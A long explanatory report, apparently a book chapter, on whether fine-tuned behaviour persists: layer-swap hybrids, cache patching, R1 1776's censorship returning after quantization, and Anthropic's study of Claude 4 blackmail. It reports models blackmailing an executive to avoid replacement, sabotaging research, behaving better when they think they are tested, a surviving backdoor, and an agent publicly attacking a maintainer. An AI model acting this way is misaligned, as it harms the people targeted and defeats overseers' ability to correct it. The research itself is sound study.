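The delay was also much shorter for French than for the artificial language. A hundred steps was only about 3.3 million tokens of training text, so a company can't assume that a behaviour it has suppressed is either still intact underneath or gone. The experiments mainly concern training on a narrower version of the original data. When Luo and colleagues instead replaced some rules with new ones, the network had to relearn parts of the language, and they left a full analysis of that case for later.

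### Running base layers inside a fine-tuned model

A second approach is to combine a fine-tuned model with its base model. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, gave both models the same text. At a chosen layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next, with those of the base model. They did this for every token, including generated ones. The result is a hybrid with base layers up to the chosen point and fine-tuned layers after it.

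The hybrid usually wrote fluent text, even though its fine-tuned layers had not been trained to handle the base model's activations. As the swap moved deeper, it behaved more like the base model rather than returning to the fine-tuned behaviour. Sharma and Trivedi call this representational inertia.

They tested six pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it with assistant training, on 100 prompts for each of five behaviours: refusing harmful requests, declining offers of power, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion), answering questions truthfully, and continuing everyday scenarios sensibly. All five tended to move towards the base model's level, but at very different depths. The table gives two of these depths as percentages of the way through the network.

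| Fine-tuned model | Depth at which refusals were halfway back to the base model's rate | Depth by which sycophancy had reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31% | 19–25% |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 19–25% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 35% | 46–60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 46–60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 46–60% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 88% | 19–25% |

The early reversals are the most informative. A hybrid made entirely of base layers is the base model, so a reversal is expected at 88 percent, when only a few fine-tuned layers are left. In Mistral-7B, more than two-thirds of the layers were still fine-tuned when refusals were halfway back to the base rate. The reversal point also differs between behaviors, so a model has no single depth of fine-tuning. Tülu-3-8B has the deepest reversal for refusals and one of the shallowest for sycophancy.

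There were exceptions. About half of the hybrid responses from Llama-2-7B were repetitive or meaningless, mainly when the swap was beyond 30 percent depth, so its results are based on fewer answers. Refusals changed least in Qwen2.5-14B, whose base model already refused often. It also kept declining power about 70 percent of the time, although its base model did so less often. Behaviour installed by fine-tuning could also survive a swap that reached far into the network. Researchers had trained one small model to have a backdoor, a response that appears only after a trigger phrase. The backdoor kept working until the swap was more than halfway through the network, and disappeared completely at about 77 percent depth.

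The hybrid's reversals depended on the base model's own processing of the same prompt. Random noise of the same size left refusals intact, and activations from an unrelated text produced gibberish, so disturbing the network was not enough to cause the reversals.

Sharma and Trivedi distinguish localization from inertia. If replacing a fine-tuned model's first ten layers with base layers brings back the base behaviour, fine-tuning may have made its important changes in those ten layers, which would be localization. It may also have made important changes in later layers that cannot overcome the activations they receive from the base layers, which would be inertia. To separate these possibilities, they ran fine-tuned layers first, followed by base layers. If the fine-tuned behaviour was localized in the early layers, those layers should have been enough to produce it in the base model.

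For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu-3-8B, they were enough at about the same depth. Results were roughly similar for declining power and answering truthfully. But for sycophancy, the reversed hybrids never reached the fine-tuned model's rate in Llama-2-7B or Tülu-3-8B. So undoing a behaviour by replacing the first ten layers does not show that the behaviour is stored in them.

Other work suggests that fine-tuning can change how a model uses its representations, and that this change isn't confined to the last few layers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their assistant-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and assistant training made those answers worse on average. For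 two models whose developers had published versions from several stages of training, Laubrock combined layers from different stages and traced the change largely to early layers.

Assistant training had the opposite effect when the task was to judge whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Every model's internal states distinguished true statements from false ones, but the answers of several base models did not reliably reflect this distinction until assistant training corrected the problem.

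Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to a set of fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved for newspaper and textbook passages, but it now tended to rate human chat messages as more likely to come from an AI than actual AI messages. A fine-tuner with perfectly accurate records of its own data could still have produced this fault.

### Habits and skills

Fine-tuning may affect how a model reads a prompt or how it writes the answer. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) separates these two effects. As a language model reads, it stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. In a standard model, earlier text influences later text only through this store, called the KV cache. A researcher can therefore have one model read the prompt, copy its cache into a second model, and have the second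 model write the answer.

Loos and Eberle took three models of 4 to 8 billion weights, all of which already had assistant training, and used LoRA to fine-tune each on 12 tasks. They sorted the tasks into three groups:

- **Conventions**, such as always answering in German or writing only in lower case.
- **Dispositions**, such as sycophancy, or the general misconduct that can follow training on bad medical advice. (This is a narrower use of the word than the usual one, which would include the conventions as well.)
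- **Capabilities**, such as extracting records in a set format or working out the pronunciation of Georgian words.

When the base model wrote its answers using the fine-tuned model's cache, it generally adopted the fine-tuned model's conventions and, to a large extent, its dispositions. For example, the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2 percent of the time, while its base model never did. The base model's rate rose to 4.8 percent when it used the fine-tuned cache for both the prompt and the answer. When the fine-tuned models used the base model's cache instead, they mostly lost their conventions and dispositions.

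Capabilities generally did not transfer, although pronunciation did in part. They depended mainly on using the fine-tuned weights to generate the text. The conventions also had exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B kept its trained habit of reasoning step by step even with the base model's cache, probably because the base model already partly had that habit.

The researchers also transferred the cache one token at a time. Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were the same in every training example, such as those in the standard system prompt and the markers around the user's message. Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA may act as a kind of steering, applied as the model reads the prompt, that activates behaviour the base model could already produce. If so, a company that rewords its system prompt after testing should test the conventions and dispositions again, because it may have changed the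 tokens they depend on.

### Fine-tuning's share of a single answer

These experiments measure average behaviour over many prompts. A certifier might also want to know how much the fine-tuning contributed to a particular answer. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) set out to measure this in *TuCo*, short for Tuning Contribution.

Each layer of a language model adds something to a running list of numbers. At every layer of the fine-tuned model, Nuti and colleagues calculate what the corresponding base layer would have added to the same list. They call this the pretraining component. Whatever else the fine-tuned layer adds is the fine-tuning component. They sum each component over all the layers, looking only at the last token, and compare the sizes of the two totals:

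TuCo = |fine-tuning total| / (|pretraining total| + |fine-tuning total|).

The size of a list is the sum of its entries, ignoring minus signs. Suppose a model has two layers, each of which adds to a list of two numbers. The base layers would add (3, 1) and (2, 2), and the fine-tuned layers add (3, 2) and (2, 3). The pretraining total is (5, 3), with size 8. The fine-tuning total is the difference between what the fine-tuned and base layers add, which is (0, 2), with size 2. TuCo is therefore 2/(2 + 8), or 0.2.

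TuCo varies with the prompt. Nuti and colleagues compared ordinary web text, which resembles pretraining data, with conversations of the kind developers use for assistant training. In eight of the nine models they tested, a randomly chosen conversation had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen piece of web text at least 89 percent of the time. In the ninth model, the figure was 63 percent.

The researchers also gave Llama 2 13B the same requests in five languages. TuCo was highest in English, lower in Japanese and Hungarian, and lowest in Swahili and Malayalam, which matches how common the languages are on the web. Some other models did not follow this order. Still, a company that fine-tunes a model in English and sells it in East Africa has reason to check whether the fine-tuning has much effect in Swahili.

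TuCo does not measure quality, since an answer that fine-tuning barely influenced may still be good. It can also miss some of what fine-tuning does. If one layer's fine-tuning component is (0, 1) and the next layer's is (0, −1), they sum to zero, even though fine-tuning changed what both layers did. But the size of the component affects behaviour. When the researchers increased it by a quarter throughout Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24 percent.

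### How far the results reach

Most of this evidence comes from open models that are small by the standards of late 2026. The largest model had 14 billion weights in Sharma and Trivedi's main comparison, 13 billion in Nuti and colleagues' work, and 8 billion in Loos and Eberle's. These experiments can't show whether as much of the base model's behaviour remains accessible in the leading commercial models, which have had much longer assistant training.

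The interventions also never happen in normal use, since a customer typing a question cannot replace a model's activations or give it another model's cache. When a hybrid returns to the base model's behaviour, part of the base model is running, so the result does not prove that the fine-tuned model would ever behave that way by itself. It does show that the later layers cannot be relied on as a safeguard against what the earlier ones pass to them.

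Heavier training appears to change models more deeply. Because the released models they compared differ in many ways, Sharma and Trivedi also fine-tuned two base models, using different methods on the same examples of refusals and ordinary answers. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, refusals were halfway back to the base rate at layers 12 to 20 after LoRA. After full fine-tuning, this happened only at layers 30 or 31, or not at all, and the late hybrids mostly wrote nonsense instead of complying. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals persisted at every layer in all five runs after full fine-tuning. Using 20 times as many examples made no consistent difference. Loos and Eberle likewise found that models relied less on their caches after full fine-tuning or training at a higher learning rate.

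The kind of training may matter too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning changed a base model's representations less than training on examples did. Sharma and Trivedi nevertheless suggest that training on examples may leave more superficial changes, which would be easier to reverse. Tülu-3-8B, the one model in their comparison trained only on examples, became much more sycophantic when they supplied the base model's activations.

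Nobody can yet predict these depths from the weights. Sharma and Trivedi looked at where fine-tuning had changed the weights most and how far the activations had moved, but neither reliably indicated where a behaviour would revert. A company would have to measure each behaviour separately in its own model, which it can do if it has the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned one, as it would with an open model. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service usually has neither, so it can only test the model's answers.

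## Perplexity's R1 1776 and the return of removed censorship

In early 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, fine-tuned an open model to remove one behaviour it had identified in advance. It tested the result and reported success. The behaviour came back when the company rounded the model's weights to make it cheaper to run.

### What Perplexity set out to remove

Perplexity built R1 1776 from DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, it often skipped the reasoning and either gave the official line or refused to answer. It did this even when run on users' own computers, so the censorship was in the weights, not just in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

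In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after discarding any that other companies' models flagged as unsafe. R1 refused only 2.7 percent of them outright and answered the rest with stock passages favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China.

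Censorship could also mean changing the subject. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 sensitive topics. Twelve requests produced an error message or a blank response. In another 72, R1 used the topic's key terms in its reasoning but none of them in its answer.

Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes Perplexity's account of its method. Human experts first listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. The company then built a classifier to recognise these topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts from users who had agreed to let Perplexity train on them. It also gathered factual answers, then trained R1 further.

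Perplexity released the new model, R1 1776, on 18 February 2025. eWeek describes one example, a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 discussed the risk that China might retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on its own set of more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, says that the model provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" and matches R1 in mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity had defined the unwanted behaviour, tested for it and checked for damage to other abilities, which is more than many fine-tuners do.

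### Searching for refusals without a list

A fixed test can only find refusals on topics its makers thought of. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the topics a model refuses to discuss without using a starting list, a task they call refusal discovery. Their program prompts a model to name subjects it might avoid, then sends it six requests about each one. If the model refuses at least three, the program records the subject and uses it to look for others.

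They first tried the program on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers have published the 36 topics in its safety training. The program found 83 percent of them, only slightly more than the 77 percent that the researchers found by asking the model directly. But with DeepSeek's model, the program found censored political topics that direct questions did not reveal.

The researchers then searched a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. Meta trained the original model, Llama-3.3-70B. DeepSeek fine-tuned it to reason like R1, and Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's version to remove the censorship. Llama answered questions on the politically sensitive topics but DeepSeek's version refused them, so the censorship came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning.

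At 8 bits per weight, Perplexity's version refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics that the 16-bit version did not refuse. These included human rights, China's political system, the Covid-19 pandemic, and a cluster covering Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. The 8-bit version still answered questions about protests in general. But when the researchers asked it to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, it skipped its reasoning and apologised that it could not answer, as DeepSeek's model does. The 16-bit version described the demonstrations.

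Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in the online service through which Perplexity supplied the model to other companies' software. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service ran the quantized version, but the company had evaluated the unquantized version during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

### How rounding could undo fine-tuning

Suppose quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.01, and a weight starts at 0.500. If fine-tuning moves it to 0.503, rounding returns it to 0.50 and the change disappears. A move to 0.506 survives and becomes somewhat larger, because the weight rounds to 0.51. Quantization could therefore remove a new behaviour that depends on many changes too small to survive rounding, and bring back the old one.

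This hypothesis about R1 1776 is a guess by participants in an online discussion, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*. Rager and colleagues did not test for a cause. Both 70-billion-weight models are public, so anyone with enough computing power could do so by comparing their weights before and after rounding.

Research on unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular material, gives the idea some support. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied several unlearning methods to models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With methods designed to protect a model's other abilities, the models kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but 83 percent after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. The researchers attribute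 this to the methods' very low learning rates, which barely change the weights.

But almost nothing returned at 8 bits, the precision at which R1 1776's censorship came back. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the largest weight in a group is 200, the points on a 4-bit grid are 25 apart and those on an 8-bit grid are about 1.6 apart. A change therefore has to be about sixteen times smaller to disappear at 8 bits.

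Forgotten knowledge does not always return at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger, but its measurements show little sign of it. Under one method, a model's score for reciting the novels stayed at zero after 4-bit rounding. In the earlier study, the score under the same method rose from 13 to 76. *KUDA* (2026) reports that the effects of its newer unlearning method generally survived at both 8 and 4 bits. Whether the knowledge returns evidently depends a good deal on the details of the training.

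### A closer test at 8 bits

*DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at the Chinese company Tencent, describes the experiment most like Perplexity's case. The team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to talk in a distinctive style, which raised its style score from 0.215 to 1.709 out of 2. When they stored the weights in a standard 8-bit format, the score fell to 1.081, a loss of about 42 percent of the gain from fine-tuning. The model's score for general ability did not fall, so a company that checked only general ability would have missed the loss of style.

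The team then tried different ways of choosing the grid. Minimizing the average squared rounding error, a common aim, lowered the style score to as little as 0.260, almost back to the base model's. Preserving the direction in which fine-tuning had moved each weight brought the score back up to as much as 1.761. This is good evidence that rounding to 8 bits can undo fine-tuning, and that a grid with a smaller average error can undo more of it.

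The 8-bit format in which DeepSeek publishes V3's weights may matter. Yu and colleagues converted the weights to 16 bits before fine-tuning, so each one started on or near a point of an 8-bit grid, like the weight at 0.500. Any change of less than half a step would then tend to disappear. Someone in the online discussion suggested something similar for R1, which DeepSeek also trained at 8 bits. That might apply to the full-size R1 1776, but the version whose censorship returned in the researchers' tests was built on Llama.

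If a weight is instead equally likely to start anywhere between two grid points, a change of 0.003 has a 30 percent chance of carrying it past a rounding boundary, which moves the rounded weight by a full 0.01. The average change is still 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. Seven in ten rounded weights stay the same and the other three move by more than three times the intended amount, so rounding preserves the fine-tuning on average but adds a lot of noise.

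### When the change survives but the behaviour does not

An experiment with a harmless preference shows that this noise can matter. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on lists of numbers written by another model instructed to prefer pandas. The lists never mentioned pandas, but the fine-tuned model picked up the preference, an effect called subliminal learning. When asked for its favourite animal, it gave "panda" a probability of 53 to 56 percent, compared with 17 percent for models trained on neutral lists.

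Little changed at 8 bits. At 4 bits, one common quantization method raised the figure to 61 to 67 percent, and another lowered it to 28 to 30 percent. The two methods' rounding errors differed in overall size by only about 4 percent, and both methods preserved more than 99 percent of the fine-tuning change along its original direction, so simple erasure of that change cannot explain the results. When Masud and Shefa shuffled one method's errors among neighbouring weights, the strength of the preference ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original value, which shows that the effect depended on which weights the errors fell on.

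The preference was much more stable in models that had learned it from text openly praising pandas. Perplexity's training was also explicit, so one might have expected its model to be less fragile than this one. But the models trained on open praise had trained for far fewer steps, and the study covers one model and one preference.

| What the researchers measured | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
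| Clusters of political topics that R1 1776 refused (Rager and colleagues) | 0 | 10 | Not tested |
| Score for reciting "forgotten" novels, one method (Zhang and colleagues) | 13 | 12 | 76 |
| Score for a trained style, out of 2 (Yu and colleagues) | 1.71 | 1.08 | Not tested |
| Probability of answering "panda" (Masud and Shefa) | 53–56% | 57% | 61–67% or 28–30% |

No single threshold fits all four results. A company can't assume that 8 bits is safe, or predict from the size of the rounding errors whether a behaviour will become stronger or weaker.

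### Fewer refusals, more slanted answers

Rager and colleagues counted refusals, so their result for the 16-bit model does not show that its answers were accurate. Perplexity's own test also looked for sanitised answers. This matters because R1, from which the model is descended, gave stock answers far more often than it refused.

Newer models may be moving further in that direction. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked four Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 for neutral to 5 for party talking points that deny established facts.

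| Model | Released | Refusals | Average slant of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The same models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. A test that counted only refusals would rate the two newest models as the least censored of the four, even though they gave the most slanted answers.

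The exact scores are less reliable than the general pattern. They come from one judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which in a related exercise marked 43 answers as evasive when a human agreed about only 14. Two of the Qwen3.5-9B answers were short scripts that the judge rated as resembling refusals. The sample of sixteen questions is also small. In a separate survey, Frank found that one model censored Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than Western ones with 8 questions of each kind, but only 9 points more often with 32.

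The language of the test can also affect the results. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square, but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese.

### The tested model and the delivered model

Perplexity evaluated one set of weights but supplied customers with another. An FAA acceptance letter for the first set would not have covered the second. Quantization rounds the weights and can change almost all of them, so the safe course would be to repeat every test on the quantized model.

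The search by Rager and colleagues exposed the returned censorship, but in this case Perplexity's existing test of 1,000 examples would probably have exposed it too, if the company had run it on the 8-bit version it was selling. That version refused to discuss Tiananmen Square and Taiwan, which are among the first subjects anyone would put on a list of topics censored in China.

Testing against a fixed list of topics has a separate weakness. The same kind of knowledge about Chinese censorship shaped both Perplexity's training data and its test, so both could easily omit a topic that the experts overlooked. Open-ended searches and methods for comparing a model with its base reduce this risk, but neither can guarantee a complete list. Even on Tulu-3-8B, where the researchers knew the right answers, their program missed about one topic in six.

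Responsibility also becomes harder to assign once a model is public. The page for R1 1776 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists 12 quantized versions. Perplexity's test results are for the original weights, so whoever installs a quantized version has to find out how it behaves.

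## How Anthropic traced Claude 4's blackmail to pretraining

In 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, found that Claude would resort to blackmail in some tests, but it did not know which stage of training was responsible. This was a harder problem than Perplexity's, because Perplexity knew from the start which behaviour it wanted to remove. Anthropic trains Claude from the beginning, so it had far better records than most fine-tuners do, but the records did not show which stage was responsible. Its researchers had to run new training experiments, and in May 2026 they reported that gaps in safety training had let the model fall back on what it learned in pretraining.

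### The blackmail tests

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated offices. In the best-known test, the model plays "Alex", an AI agent that reads and sends email for a fictional company and has instructions to serve American interests. Alex learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to replace it with a system that has different goals, and that Kyle is having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the replacement, though nobody had suggested blackmail.

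The researchers had deliberately closed off the gentler options. According to the emails, colleagues had failed to change Kyle's mind, the board was out of reach, and his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The results show what models will do when they have no gentler option, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen in a real office. Anthropic knew of no real case at the time.

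The table gives some of the blackmail rates, each from 100 runs.

| Model | Conflicting goals and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, so a test with routine emails would have missed the tendency. Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent. In another 500 runs, the prompt told Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed Kyle in 55 percent of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent when it wrote that it was being tested.

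Anthropic calls this behaviour agentic misalignment, meaning that a model acting on its own intentionally takes harmful actions to pursue a goal. The developers had trained their models separately but probably on much of the same internet text, so the behaviour could plausibly have come from pretraining. It could also plausibly have come from a gap that all the developers had left in their safety training.

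### Three explanations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the behaviour of Claude 4, the generation that includes Opus 4 and Sonnet 4:

- Safety training had accidentally encouraged it.
- Other training, such as training in useful skills, had generalised badly.
- Safety training had not covered situations like this one, so the model reverted to what pretraining had taught it.

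Anthropic's researchers now think the blackmail happened largely because the model reverted to its pretraining. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chats without tools. That was enough while people mostly used Claude for chat, but in the blackmail test the model plays Alex, an AI that sends emails on its own. Like Ariane 4's guidance software, the safety training had a good record in one kind of use and then had to work in another. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way an AI in such a story would, and many AIs in science fiction turn on people.

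If this is right, the model should behave worse when its role is further from the Claude character that safety training shaped. The researchers tested this in a scenario where Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude. It still misbehaved quite often as Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

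They then tried to change how the model expected AIs to behave. They took a model fresh from pretraining and trained it on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. They then gave general chat training to both this model and a copy that had not seen the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved much less, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations.

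This is good evidence that text about AIs affects how a model behaves as an agent. It is weaker evidence that the blackmail came from pretraining, because the stories might have helped even if a faulty reward had caused it.

In a further experiment to address the gap in coverage more directly, the researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to simple chat exercises used for safety training. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools did not help answer them. Even so, misbehaviour in the agent tests fell faster during training when these exercises were included. The improvement was small, but it is what one would expect if the model had learned to apply its safety training mainly to plain chats.

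The evidence against the other two explanations comes mostly from a reinforcement learning experiment. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them already trained on documents about the constitution, and trained them all on exercises aimed at harmlessness. Alignment improved even in the version without the documents. If safety training had been encouraging blackmail, one would expect alignment to worsen. The exercises did not cover skills such as coding, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training in those skills had generalised badly, which remains the least well tested of the three explanations.

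### Good behaviour and good reasons

The researchers first tried to fix the behavior by training on near-copies of the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an AI that inspects damaged ship propellers could sabotage a rival system before a trial that will decide which of them gets the work.

Anthropic fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted temptations to misbehave. The model was then tested in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent, even though every training example showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the tests.

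The responses improved when the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to oppose deception and to think carefully about the role of AI agents. They then removed these instructions and fine-tuned the model on the answers alone. The AI refused to misbehave in both datasets, but it explained its ethical reasons at greater length in the new one. Training on the best of these datasets reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

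In the most efficient data set, the user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, the person in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity wants to let automated defences shut off more of the network without human approval. The AI declines to recommend a limit, asks why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only the steps that are easy to reverse.

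| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with ordinary refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with better-reasoned refusals | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered greatly. As a last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, almost as high as with no extra training. A fine-tuner who recorded only the data set's topic and size would have left out the rewriting that made it effective.

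Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than only demonstrating it. Differences in the amount of data don't explain the results, since they found a similar pattern when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each set. But they don't fully understand why these methods work, and all the experiments used one company's models and training system.

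### Why Sonnet 4.5's score was misleading

Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on near-copies of the tests. Sonnet 4.5 then had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

This is probably because Sonnet 4.5 had learned how to behave in one kind of scene. Opus 4.5 had learned from documents about Claude's character, well-reasoned answers and a wider range of exercises, none of which closely resembled the tests. Because the two models also differ in other ways, a controlled comparison of fine-tuned versions of Sonnet 4 is more convincing. In a broader automated assessment, the version trained on 3 million tokens of advice misbehaved less than the versions trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests.

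Opus 4.5 scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests, so a certifier looking only at those results could not have distinguished it from Sonnet 4.5. The Opus 4.5 result was evidence about how the model would handle an unfamiliar situation, while the Sonnet 4.5 result mainly showed that training had worked on familiar ones. Similarly, the faulty square root routine passed its test because the tester had taken the expected answer from the code. Anyone relying on a safety score therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model on anything like the test.

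### Changing the model's picture of AI

The story experiment was small, so the researchers scaled it up. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on text that another model wrote to resemble pretraining data. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, some of them critical. Training on more than 300 million tokens of this material, including some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent. A version with more emphasis on stories about admirable AIs cut it from 65 to 19 percent.

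These figures aren't comparable with those for Sonnet 4 in the last table, because they measure blackmail alone, in models that had received only a little general chat training after the documents. A model that blackmails someone in one run out of five is still far from safe. But the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the researchers found that it added to the gains from their other methods.

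Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from chats containing the same information. The researchers worried that a model might just memorise the text, but the models that answered open-ended questions about it well also tended to blackmail less. The models, even Opus 4.5, still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests that they had not fully taken on the character the documents described.

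It is not clear which features of the stories matter. Many described how the AI stayed calm, set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism in difficult but ordinary conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think this helped, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a broader theory behind much of this work. It argues that a model learns in pretraining to imitate a huge range of characters, because predicting what people and fictional beings will say requires some grasp of what they are like. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. Where this training has left the Assistant's behaviour unclear, the model can draw on other AIs it has read about.

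Some of the evidence comes from two experiments. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips. That is a stock example from discussions of AI takeover, and it is hard to see how Claude's later training could have rewarded it. In the other experiment, researchers trained a model on text stating that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. The theory may also explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to general misconduct.

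The theory implies that a base model comes with many characters besides the one its developer advertises. A fine-tuner's data may unintentionally make one of them more prominent.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. On one view, the network is a neutral simulator, and only the characters it simulates have goals. On a rival view, which is popular, the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant, so knowing the Assistant's character would not be enough to predict what the system will do.

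Intermediate cases are also possible. Suppose a model can imitate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to answer as Alice on most subjects and as Bob on questions about the Olympics. The system as a whole would then deceive the user, but a search for a dishonest character would find none, because Alice isn't lying and Bob really doesn't know the results.

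Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that counts against the simplest form of the theory. They gave Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model was continuing the user's message, not speaking as the Assistant, but it still gave an 88 percent probability to "heads", which meant the probability problem, and 1 percent to "tails". Across many such pairs of tasks, the pretrained model, before any later training, usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Later training had evidently done more than choose who speaks in the Assistant's part of a conversation.

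Other researchers' results also suggest limits. Minder and colleagues found that a small share of internal features exist only in models with later training. Donoway and colleagues found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. If later training can create abilities, it might also create goals. Marks and colleagues expect this to become more likely as developers do more later training.

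The theory is also difficult to refute. Marks and colleagues generally count humanlike behaviour as evidence for it. When a model outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or complies with a harmful request because it includes a string of gibberish, they suggest that the network is simulating the Assistant character badly. They may be right, but the theory then makes few predictions that could fail. A certifier also can't yet use it to predict which character a model will fall back on in an untested situation.

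### New failures in 2026

By 2026, a real incident had occurred that somewhat resembled the blackmail tests. After a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) mention this case in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* before describing new failures they found in simulations. They also note that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

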